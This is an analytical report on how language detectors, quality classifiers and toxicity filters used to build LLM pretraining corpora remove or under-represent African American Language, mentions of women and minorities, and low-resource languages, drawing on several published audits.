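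The study found two reasons why language detection can remove English text. Detectors sometimes misclassified the names of people, products and places as foreign words. Other pages did mix languages, such as those with a Chinese translation beside the English. Because a detector usually gives the whole page one score, the English text can be removed along with the translation.

With the same controls, fastText's language detector scores a page from the United States about 0.19 standard deviations higher than one from Asia, but the quality classifier that uses GPT-3's reference corpus scores the American page 0.06 standard deviations lower. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The perplexity filter is closer to the language detector, scoring the American page 0.15 higher. National wealth does not appear to explain these patterns, because the weak correlations with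 a country's economic output disappeared when China was excluded.

The study probably understates the loss of English from outside the main English-speaking countries. It includes only pages that fastText had already rated at least 50% likely to be English, so it misses English pages rated lower. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, whereas a real pipeline applies several in turn. They did not study race or gender, because few websites state either and guessing risked mislabelling people.

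### How much African American Language is in the corpora?

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mainly English corpora for African American Language (AAL). They searched most of the corpora in full and took samples from the largest. They used a detector that other researchers had trained on tweets, which estimates how closely a text matches each of several varieties of language. They counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most likely label.

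| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is uncertain. The paper reports 0.18% (± 0.09 points), but its counts of 684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million give 0.39%. Either figure would be the highest in the table.

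Deas and colleagues conclude that all these corpora under-represent AAL relative to the US population. That comparison is rough, because not all African Americans speak AAL and those who do may not use it when they write for the web. Comparing the corpora with each other is more informative, especially FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, because the difference between those two mostly reflects the classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu. The share of documents labelled AAL is about 30 times smaller in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Because so few documents are labelled AAL, this means the classifier kept them at about a thirtieth of the rate for other documents.

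### What does the AAL detector actually find?

These counts depend on the detector, so Deas and colleagues had people check its labels. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 C4 texts that the detector had labelled AAL. They judged whether each text contained any identifiable feature of the variety, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving".

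| Detector's probability that the text is AAL | Texts in which readers found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the texts it mislabelled as African American Language (AAL) were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble AAL vocabulary but are not sentences.

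The true amount of AAL could still be higher or lower than the counts suggest. The readers saw only texts with a probability of at least 0.5, while about four-fifths of the C4 documents labelled AAL scored lower. They also read only texts the detector had picked out, so the check does not measure how much AAL the detector missed.

Some of the AAL-like text also appears to be hip-hop lyrics rather than everyday language. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with lyrics collected by Deas and colleagues. They regard this as a minimum because their collection was incomplete and spellings vary. But eight tokens is only about six words, so some matches may be coincidences.

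The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to have been written by a human. The rest included posts from corporate social media accounts that had borrowed phrases such as "ball out", and forum posts in exaggerated slang. The readers may have rejected some genuine writing, since native speakers in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. Some documents were in other varieties, such as a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

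Adding more of this AAL text could worsen the portrayal of AAL speakers. The readers judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. Both figures are weak evidence because the readers hardly agreed on which texts had these problems.

### Do quality filters favour White Mainstream English?

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, most of them quality filters. They used equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in AAL and White Mainstream English (WME), their term for the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave WME a higher average score than AAL.

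Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. This is surprising because Wikipedia's prose is so formal, and *Data Caricatures* does not explain it. These classifiers may have been responding to the documents' subject matter. In the *AboutMe* tests, the Wikipedia classifier kept 21% of pages about music, twice the overall rate, and many documents labelled AAL contain the names of musicians.

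The comparison has a serious weakness. For the AAL group, the team chose documents to which the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8, but the native speakers found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents in the AAL group were not AAL, and a filter that removes lists of search terms is working as intended. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters give lower scores to shorter texts.

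A second experiment relied less on the detector. Deas and colleagues ran the same 16 filters on hip-hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of AAL speakers in conversation. Eleven filters scored the natural speech in the transcripts higher than either the lyrics or the tweets, the kinds of text that make up much of the AAL online. Twelve scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. There was no matching set of WME transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally in speech.

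Transcripts like these are rare on the web, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than filtering does. This is plausible for everyday speech, but the thirtyfold drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu suggests that a strict filter can also remove nearly all the AAL-like text in the crawl.

### Why do strict thresholds enlarge small gaps?

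An average score does not show how many pages a group will lose, because that also depends on the threshold. Suppose that the scores of groups A and B each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that B's average is *d* standard deviations below A's. Set the scale so that A has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *t* be the threshold. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the retention rates are

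r_A = 1 − Φ(t)

r_B = 1 − Φ(t + d)

With a gap of 0.3, the groups overlap so much that a random page from B outscores a random page from A 42% of the time. Yet B's relative loss grows quickly as the filter becomes stricter.

| Share of A's pages kept | Threshold *t* | Share of B's pages kept | r_B/r_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 83.7% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0 | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 5.7% | 0.57 |
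| 1% | 2.33 | 0.43% | 0.43 |

The reason lies in the shape of the curves. At any score x, the height of B's curve divided by the height of A's is

exp(−dx − d²/2)

The ratio of B to A at score x falls steadily as x rises. With d = 0.3, it is 0.96 at A's average, 0.65 at the threshold that keeps 10% of A, and 0.48 at the threshold that keeps 1%. Making a filter stricter therefore removes the middle of both curves, where the groups are almost equally common, and leaves only the upper end, where B is less common than A.

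Which pages a threshold removes depends only on how they rank. The result therefore holds even if the raw scores are not normally distributed, as long as some rescaling that preserves the ranking would make both groups' scores normal with the same spread.

The assumption of equal spread matters more. If B's standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1, the ratio would be 0.94 when A keeps 10% and 1.43 when A keeps 1%, so B would keep a larger share than A under the strictest filter. If B's standard deviation were 0.8, the ratio at 10% would be only 0.24. An auditor therefore has to measure retention at the threshold developers use.

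In the *AboutMe* data, individuals owned 25.0% of the websites. When the classifier with GPT-3's reference corpus removed the bottom 10% of pages, their share barely changed, at 25.3%. When it kept only the top 10%, their share rose to 37.0%. Organisations were retained at 0.98 times the rate of individuals under the lenient filter and 0.57 times under the strict one. A gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups' scores would also give a ratio of 0.57 under the strict filter, but 0.93 under the lenient one, so the real distributions differ mainly near the top.

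However, a small gap cannot explain the loss of AAL-like text from FineWeb-Edu. If that classifier keeps about 9% of other pages, a thirtyfold difference requires a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations under the same model. AAL-like documents must score far lower than the rest, probably because they include many song lyrics and lists of search terms as well as writing in dialect.

### Filters that learn from large models' grades

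*Data Caricatures* also has the most direct evidence on how filters trained on a large language model's grades treat AAL. Six of its 16 filters appear to rely on a large model's judgements: the FineWeb-Edu classifier, AskLLM, which asks a model to rate each page, and four QuRating filters, one for each of its criteria. At least five of these six gave WME higher average scores, since two of the three filters that didn't were Wikipedia classifiers. The doubts about the test documents apply to these results too.

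No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the audits on newer filters of this kind. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that three of these newer filters reward an encyclopedic style, but did not group the pages by author. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) measured how often filters remove mentions of social groups, but they studied filters for harmful text. The 2026 survey by Ziems and colleagues still cites the school newspaper study as evidence that developers' values shape quality filters.

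Some indirect evidence suggests that the grading models may be biased by dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets for positive and negative traits from 1 to 5. For positive traits, tweets in AAL more often received scores of 1 to 3, while tweets in standard American English more often received 4 or 5. The pattern was largely reversed for negative traits. A model with this bias could pass it on to a classifier trained on its grades. But rating tweets for these traits differs from rating web pages for educational value, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

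Regional varieties of English may face a similar disadvantage. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American English has an advantage in training data, in how models represent words, and in the text they produce. It does not isolate the effect of quality filters.

Developers' own tests can easily miss such gaps. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes an analysis of regional and cultural bias, but for languages with few benchmarks, it tests classifiers by comparing their scores on synthetic, encyclopedia-like text, which it treats as better, with their scores on ordinary web pages. A classifier that gave low scores to all informal writing would do well on that test.

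## What do filters for harmful text remove?

Many pipelines also try to remove pornography, hate speech and abuse, using blocklists, toxicity classifiers or both. These filters catch a lot of harmful text, but they also remove pages that only mention sex, a minority or an insult, because it is far easier to detect a word automatically than to determine why the writer used it.

### Blocked addresses and blocked words

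UT1 is a common blocklist of web addresses that schools use to control internet access. It has about 3.7 million entries for adult sites. People and automated tools add to it, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of OSCAR that uses the list. UT1 also includes some social networks where users can post adult material, so blocking them also removes harmless posts.

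The best-known word blocklist is the one Google used for C4. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, originally compiled it to keep obscene words out of search suggestions. It includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs. Filtering removed so much text containing "sex" that the tokenizer Google built from the cleaned text has no token for the word and splits it into "s" and "ex".

Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough. If a listed word appears by chance once in every 20,000 words of harmless prose, a 200-word page has a 1% chance of removal and a 10,000-word page has a 39% chance. Figures in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* fit this pattern. The list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but the removed pages held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining pages averaged about 430. Part of this difference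 may arise because pornographic pages are longer than most.

### Toxicity classifiers

The most influential toxicity classifier is Perspective. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service, and publishers used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 29 of them used it to filter training data.

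Other developers have trained their own classifiers on labeled comments that Jigsaw published. *Dolma* trained two small fastText models, one for hate and one for sexually explicit text, and deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The lower threshold generally gave better test results, but *Dolma* used the higher one because it needed the tokens.

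Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a larger classifier on 320,000 of Jigsaw's examples, aiming to match Perspective. They evaluated it by how closely its scores followed Perspective's on 50,000 crawled documents. A classifier that does well on this test will probably share many of Perspective's mistakes.

### Why a mention can look like an attack

These classifiers learn which words tend to occur in toxic comments. Suppose that "gay" appears in 1% of the toxic comments in the training set and 0.1% of the others, because people often used it as an insult. If the set contains equal numbers of both, the probability that a comment with this word is toxic is

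P(toxic | "gay") = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

A simple classifier will give the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because "gay" is the only word in it that affects the score much. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its Perspective classifier made this mistake. On a whole page, other words could outweigh "gay", but a filter that scores each sentence separately has fewer words to use.

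Developers can also misread the score and choose a threshold that looks cautious but removes mostly harmless text. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a test set in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a text scoring 0.8 in such a set has an 80% chance of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 4% of a crawl is toxic, the odds for a text with the same score are 4 × 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 6, which is a 14% chance.

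Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it is about or what it replies to. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it gave high scores to AAL, to slurs that people use about themselves and to replies that oppose hate, but missed hatred expressed in polite words. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training comments, so outsiders can measure these errors but not trace their causes.

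Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. So two developers who used the same threshold in different years could have removed quite different text. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to rerun a filter that used it after that.

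### What C4's blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 random pages that C4's word list had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, video games and baby care.

They then searched for 22 identity terms and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. The measure, pointwise mutual information, is

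PMI = log(removal rate of pages with the term / removal rate of all pages)

A term scores 0 if the filter removes pages containing it at the average rate. Words for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. The audit ranks the terms but does not give a removal rate for each.

A high score does not show that the removals were mistaken. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample was therefore the kind of text the list was meant to catch.

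The audit also labelled each page's variety of English, with the same detector that Deas and colleagues later used:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The list kept 58% of the pages labelled African American and 93.8% of those labelled White-aligned, so this filter alone cut the ratio of AAL-like to White-aligned text by 38%. Later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a similar drop of 37%. Because the detector often mislabels text as AAL, the loss of genuine AAL could be larger or smaller.

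The blocklist also changed the mix of AAL features in C4. In the unfiltered version, Deas and colleagues' software detected the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", more often than any other feature. This omission was far less prominent after filtering. The change could affect some speakers more than others, because the use of such features varies by region and class.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word blocklists on web text.

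### What do developers say they do?

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models, most of them chosen from public leaderboards. They identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of a corpus:

| Strategy | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only established collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have recommended | GPT-3 |
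| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble good text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with high toxicity scores | Dolma |
| Rule-based | Remove text that contains listed words or breaks other rules | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Remove listed websites | Falcon |
| People in the loop | Ask people to choose or check text | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

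The first three rows describe ways of selecting good text, and they belong in the table only if good text is also harmless. Reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, describe no strategy. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to protect vulnerable groups from the side effects of filtering. They name Dolma as an exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

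### Seven filters and the people they remove

The same study tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, all from an August 2024 crawl. Software found people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The average sample contained 128,000 mentions of people. The study's "post-colonial" group also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

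The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. Hatebase is a list of slurs, profanity-check is the classifier used for the Pile, and the last two filters are quality classifiers.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
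| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Pornography explains part of this gap. In the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among Western women, though it was not among their five most common before filtering. The word that most often triggered the C4 list was "dick", which is also a man's name, so the list may have removed some of the sentences about men by accident. The test probably understates the losses in C4 because it removed single sentences, whereas Google dropped the whole page.

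The quality classifiers had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. They also removed far more text, so they had a larger effect on the overall balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The figures in the table imply that the C4 blocklist alone would lower this to 21.2%, while the classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Anyone who audited only the harm filters would wrongly expect filtering to reduce women's share of mentions.

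Quality filtering could not replace harm filtering, because it kept a larger share of the sentences marked as harmful than of sentences overall. The classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had marked as harmful. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the marked ones. Well-written text can be offensive, and some of the marked sentences were probably ordinary journalism or history. For example, the five most frequent matches for Hatebase included "slave" and "married to".

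The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged just 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did, so what counts as harmful depends on which tool a developer chooses.

The study covers only people in Wikidata, who are mostly Western and mostly men. It shows how filters treat text about well-known people, and its results may not apply to text by or about anyone else.

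### Which groups' mentions do filters flag?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci and colleagues studied groups as well as named people. They ran sentences from about 103,000 crawled documents through four filters: the C4 blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. For each group, the table gives the share of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged.

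| Group mentioned | C4 blocklist | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

Of these four filters, only the C4 blocklist clearly over-flags mentions of transgender people and women, although the paper concludes that filters over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The filters also agreed very little. The blocklist flagged nearly all the Central American sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged one in twelve.

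The rates are far higher than those in the 2025 study because the team calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They therefore show what share of those sentences each filter flagged, not how likely a sentence about a given group is to be removed. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of every 1,000 about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, the C4 blocklist would flag 77 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 97 of every 1,000 about cisgender people, the reverse of the bias that the table suggests.

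The published rates also conflict with the description of the sample. If every sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, the rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. Some sentences must have entered the sample another way, perhaps because the team used a lower threshold to select sentences than to calculate the rates.

The Central American figures seem to reflect the same text repeated many times more than prejudice against the region. For example, a group of pages advertising sex in Costa Rica could produce a rate of 99.3% on a list of sexual words and a rate near zero on a list of slurs. The paper does not report removing duplicates or give the number of documents the sentences came from, so readers cannot confirm this from the published results.

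The sample must have contained at least 400 sentences, because a smaller one could not produce a rate of 0.2%. One safety model in the study flagged 66% of these sentences, compared with roughly 40% for other regions, yet the paper reports the difference as significant only at the 5% level. With 400 unrelated sentences, that difference would be more than ten times the standard error. If the test accounted for sentences from the same document, the weak result suggests that most of the sentences came from a few documents. Until someone repeats the analysis on deduplicated text, these figures are poor evidence of regional bias.

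### Text that passes, and text that people would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also checked 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. They used three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences as unsafe. Many of these classifications concerned privacy, copyright or politics, which the filters are not designed to detect. But one guardrail, MD-Judge, placed 2,948 sentences, about 1.1% of those checked, in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals, the kind of text that three of the four filters target.

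The guardrails make mistakes too, so not all of these sentences were harmful. They also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. For Meta's Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%.

Two linguistics undergraduates then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students most often chose to keep text because it contained practical information, and they also wanted to preserve political opinions and the representation of groups.

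The sample behind the 88.5% contained more doubtful cases than a normal run would, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly nine in ten removals are mistakes. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, since both kept most of them. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46.

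Their standard was also debatable. They recommended keeping 22 sentences, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They recommended removing 41 others for presenting sex workers as commodities. A developer could reasonably want neither kind of advertisement in a corpus. Still, the annotations show that people who consider what would be lost by removing a text make very different decisions from the filters.

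### How much harmful text is there to remove?

The case for filtering depends on how much harmful text a crawl contains. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They distinguished "toxic" pages, which promote or contain harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it neutrally, as news reports and health advice do.

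| Kind of harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

If 4.1% of pages are toxic, a crawl of 2.16 billion pages would contain almost 90 million toxic ones, and a developer who filtered nothing would train on a great deal of pornography and abuse. C4's share of toxic sexual pages is less than a quarter of Common Crawl's, which suggests that its word list removes much of what Google wanted to remove. But C4's share of hateful pages is no lower than Common Crawl's. C4 also comes from an older crawl and went through other filters, so the word list can't account for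 every difference.

For every kind of harm except sexual content, the share of topical pages is roughly twice as high in C4 as in Common Crawl, probably because the other filters removed so many shopping pages. The word list may have prevented a similar increase for sexual topics by removing sex education and medical advice along with the pornography.

A word list is also easy to evade, and some writers do so by respelling listed words or replacing letters with asterisks. Deas and colleagues found many examples of this in the AAL-like text that remained in C4. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) classed only 0.01% of C4's documents as toxic with a word-based search, but 5.75% with a classifier. The second figure is probably too high, because the classifier counted a document as toxic if it flagged a single sentence.

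Their study also gives some support for the blocklist. The native speakers of AAL who read samples from C4 judged more of the text inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without the blocklist than in the filtered one. The list therefore removed many texts that members of the affected community also objected to. However, the readers seldom agreed on individual texts, so the result supports removing some of the material but doesn't show which texts should go.

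### Classifiers that consider context

Newer classifiers are designed to distinguish harmful pages from pages that discuss harm. Mendu and colleagues used a detailed prompt to have GPT-4o judge the intent of 253,000 pages. They then used these judgments to train HarmFormer, a model small enough to run on a large corpus. HarmFormer processes up to 1,024 tokens at once, whereas Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text.

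Two experts labelled 491 web pages for a test. Of the pages the prompt flagged, 87% were toxic (its precision), and it flagged 79% of all the toxic pages (its recall). Perspective had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%. The prompt's results depended heavily on the model, and its recall fell to 23% with Google's Gemma 2.

Hate remained difficult to detect. For hate and violence, the prompt had 73% precision and 61% recall. HarmFormer had only 59% and 44%, even though the researchers compared it with the prompt's labels rather than people's. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or attack without endorsing it. News about violence against a minority would therefore still be at risk of removal.

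A filter that catches more toxic text can also remove more harmless text. On OpenAI's public test set of 1,680 short texts, HarmFormer found 84% of the toxic ones and Perspective found 55%. But judging from the published precision figures, HarmFormer also wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless texts, compared with about 5% for Perspective. HarmFormer was trained on whole web pages, which may have put it at a disadvantage on short texts. Mendu and colleagues do not report error rates by dialect or identity group, so it is unclear whether the new classifiers treat groups more equally than the old ones.

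Developers can also keep some of the content of a page that they consider unsafe. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter trained on 10,000 examples labelled by experts. The final score is the higher of two classifiers' scores, which lets fewer unsafe pages through but flags more safe ones. The developers then have a model rewrite harmful material with an explanation of the dangers, to preserve historical and scientific facts. A page flagged by mistake would keep its information but lose its author's wording.

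## How well do the pipelines serve languages other than English?

Mislabelled pages often harm a small language's corpus more than an English one, because the small corpus consists of whatever pages a language detector assigned to that language, and the developers may not know anyone who can read them. An English corpus can contain a few million mislabelled pages without much harm.

A crawl of a billion pages might contain only 1,000, or one in a million, in the language a developer wants. If a language detector finds all 1,000 but also gives the same label to one in ten thousand of the other pages, it adds about 100,000 pages in the wrong language. The resulting corpus has about 101,000 pages, 99% of them in other languages.

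In general, let *p* be the language's share of the crawl, *r* the share of its pages that the detector accepts, and *f* the share of all other pages that it wrongly accepts. Then

share of the corpus in the right language = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. For 90% of the corpus to be in the right language, the detector in this example could wrongly accept at most one page in nine million.

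An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If the test contained 1,000 pages in each of 100 languages, the same detector would wrongly accept only about 10 of the 99,000 pages in other languages, and 99% of the pages it accepted would be in the right language.

Raising the language-identification threshold helps only if pages in the wrong language score lower than pages in the right one. Many of the wrong pages are in a larger, closely related language and score well. *FineWeb2* reports that such pages sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's corpus.

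### What readers found in five early collections

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, proficient in about 70 languages between them, to read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language corpora. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of the corpora and judged fewer than half the sentences usable in 87.

The corpora came from five collections. Two of them, OSCAR and mC4 (Google's multilingual version of C4), contain ordinary web text. The other three pair sentences with their supposed translations.

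| Collection | Correct sentences, every language counted equally | Correct sentences, weighted by size | Languages under 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 87.2% | 98.7% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 9 of 48 |
| ParaCrawl | 76.1% | 83.0% | 4 of 21 |
| CCAligned | 29.3% | 53.5% | 44 of 65 |
| WikiMatrix | 23.7% | 50.6% | 19 of 20 |

The gap between the two averages explains why few people had noticed the problem. A random sentence from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, and the text in all eight was nearly perfect. Developers had also tested their collections mainly on large languages.

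Some of the errors arose because a detector can only choose from the languages on its list. Much of mC4's "Shona" was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, which the detector had no label for. Much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. In JW300, a collection taken from a religious website, 48 corpora were labeled with sign-language codes but contained mostly English or Spanish text, probably because the pages had videos with sign-language interpreters.

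When Kreutzer and colleagues cleaned up the worst CCAligned corpora with a stronger detector, the median share of correct sentences rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter discarded over three-quarters of the correct sentences. In the Lingala corpus, the share rose from 8% to 80%, but only about 3,000 of the 22,000 sentences were left.

"Quality at a Glance" warns of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives an impression of progress that the text does not support. A listed language can have almost no text in the corpus.

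The audit deliberately favoured the smallest languages, so its totals do not represent multilingual corpora in general. Only one person judged each line, and some judged languages they did not speak. But in a sample of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a sentence was correct, which is enough to identify a corpus that is mostly rubbish.

### How accurate are detectors on web text?

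Detectors have improved since then, but their published accuracy figures come mostly from tests on clean text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set built from Common Crawl web pages. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, labelled lines in languages they spoke. The test set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have at least 100 lines.

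The team compared eight detectors on this set and on several older ones, including FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated encyclopedic sentences. The table gives F1 scores, averaged so that every language counts equally. False matches and missed lines both lower the score.

| Detector | Clean text, languages it covers | Web text, languages it covers | Web text, all 109 | Languages covered, of 109 |
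|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96 |
| fastText (218 languages) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 68 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 70 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 55 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 23 |

Every detector did worse on web text than on clean sentences. GlotLID, which was the best on clean sentences, fell by 28 points. CLD2, a much older program from Google, did best on web text in the languages it covers, but it has no label for 41 of the 109 languages.

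English fragments end up in small corpora when GlotLID mislabels them. It labelled a list of football tags mentioning Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the title of a piano quartet by Fauré as Afrikaans. About 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl are in English, so if a language has only a few thousand pages, even a rare mistake can add enough English to outnumber them.

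Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled all the test sets and compared detectors on languages that they share:

| Language group | Detector | F1 | Wrongly accepted lines, average per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 widely supported languages | GlotLID | 91.6 | 0.1% |
| | CLD2 | 84.7 | 0.2% |
| | CLD3 | 61.6 | 1.4% |
| African languages | GlotLID | 88.7 | 0.02% |
| | FUN-LangID | 73.5 | 0.08% |
| | AfroLID | 71.8 | 0.7% |
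| 1,351 languages | GlotLID | 87.8 | 0.006% |
| | FUN-LangID | 76.3 | 0.02% |

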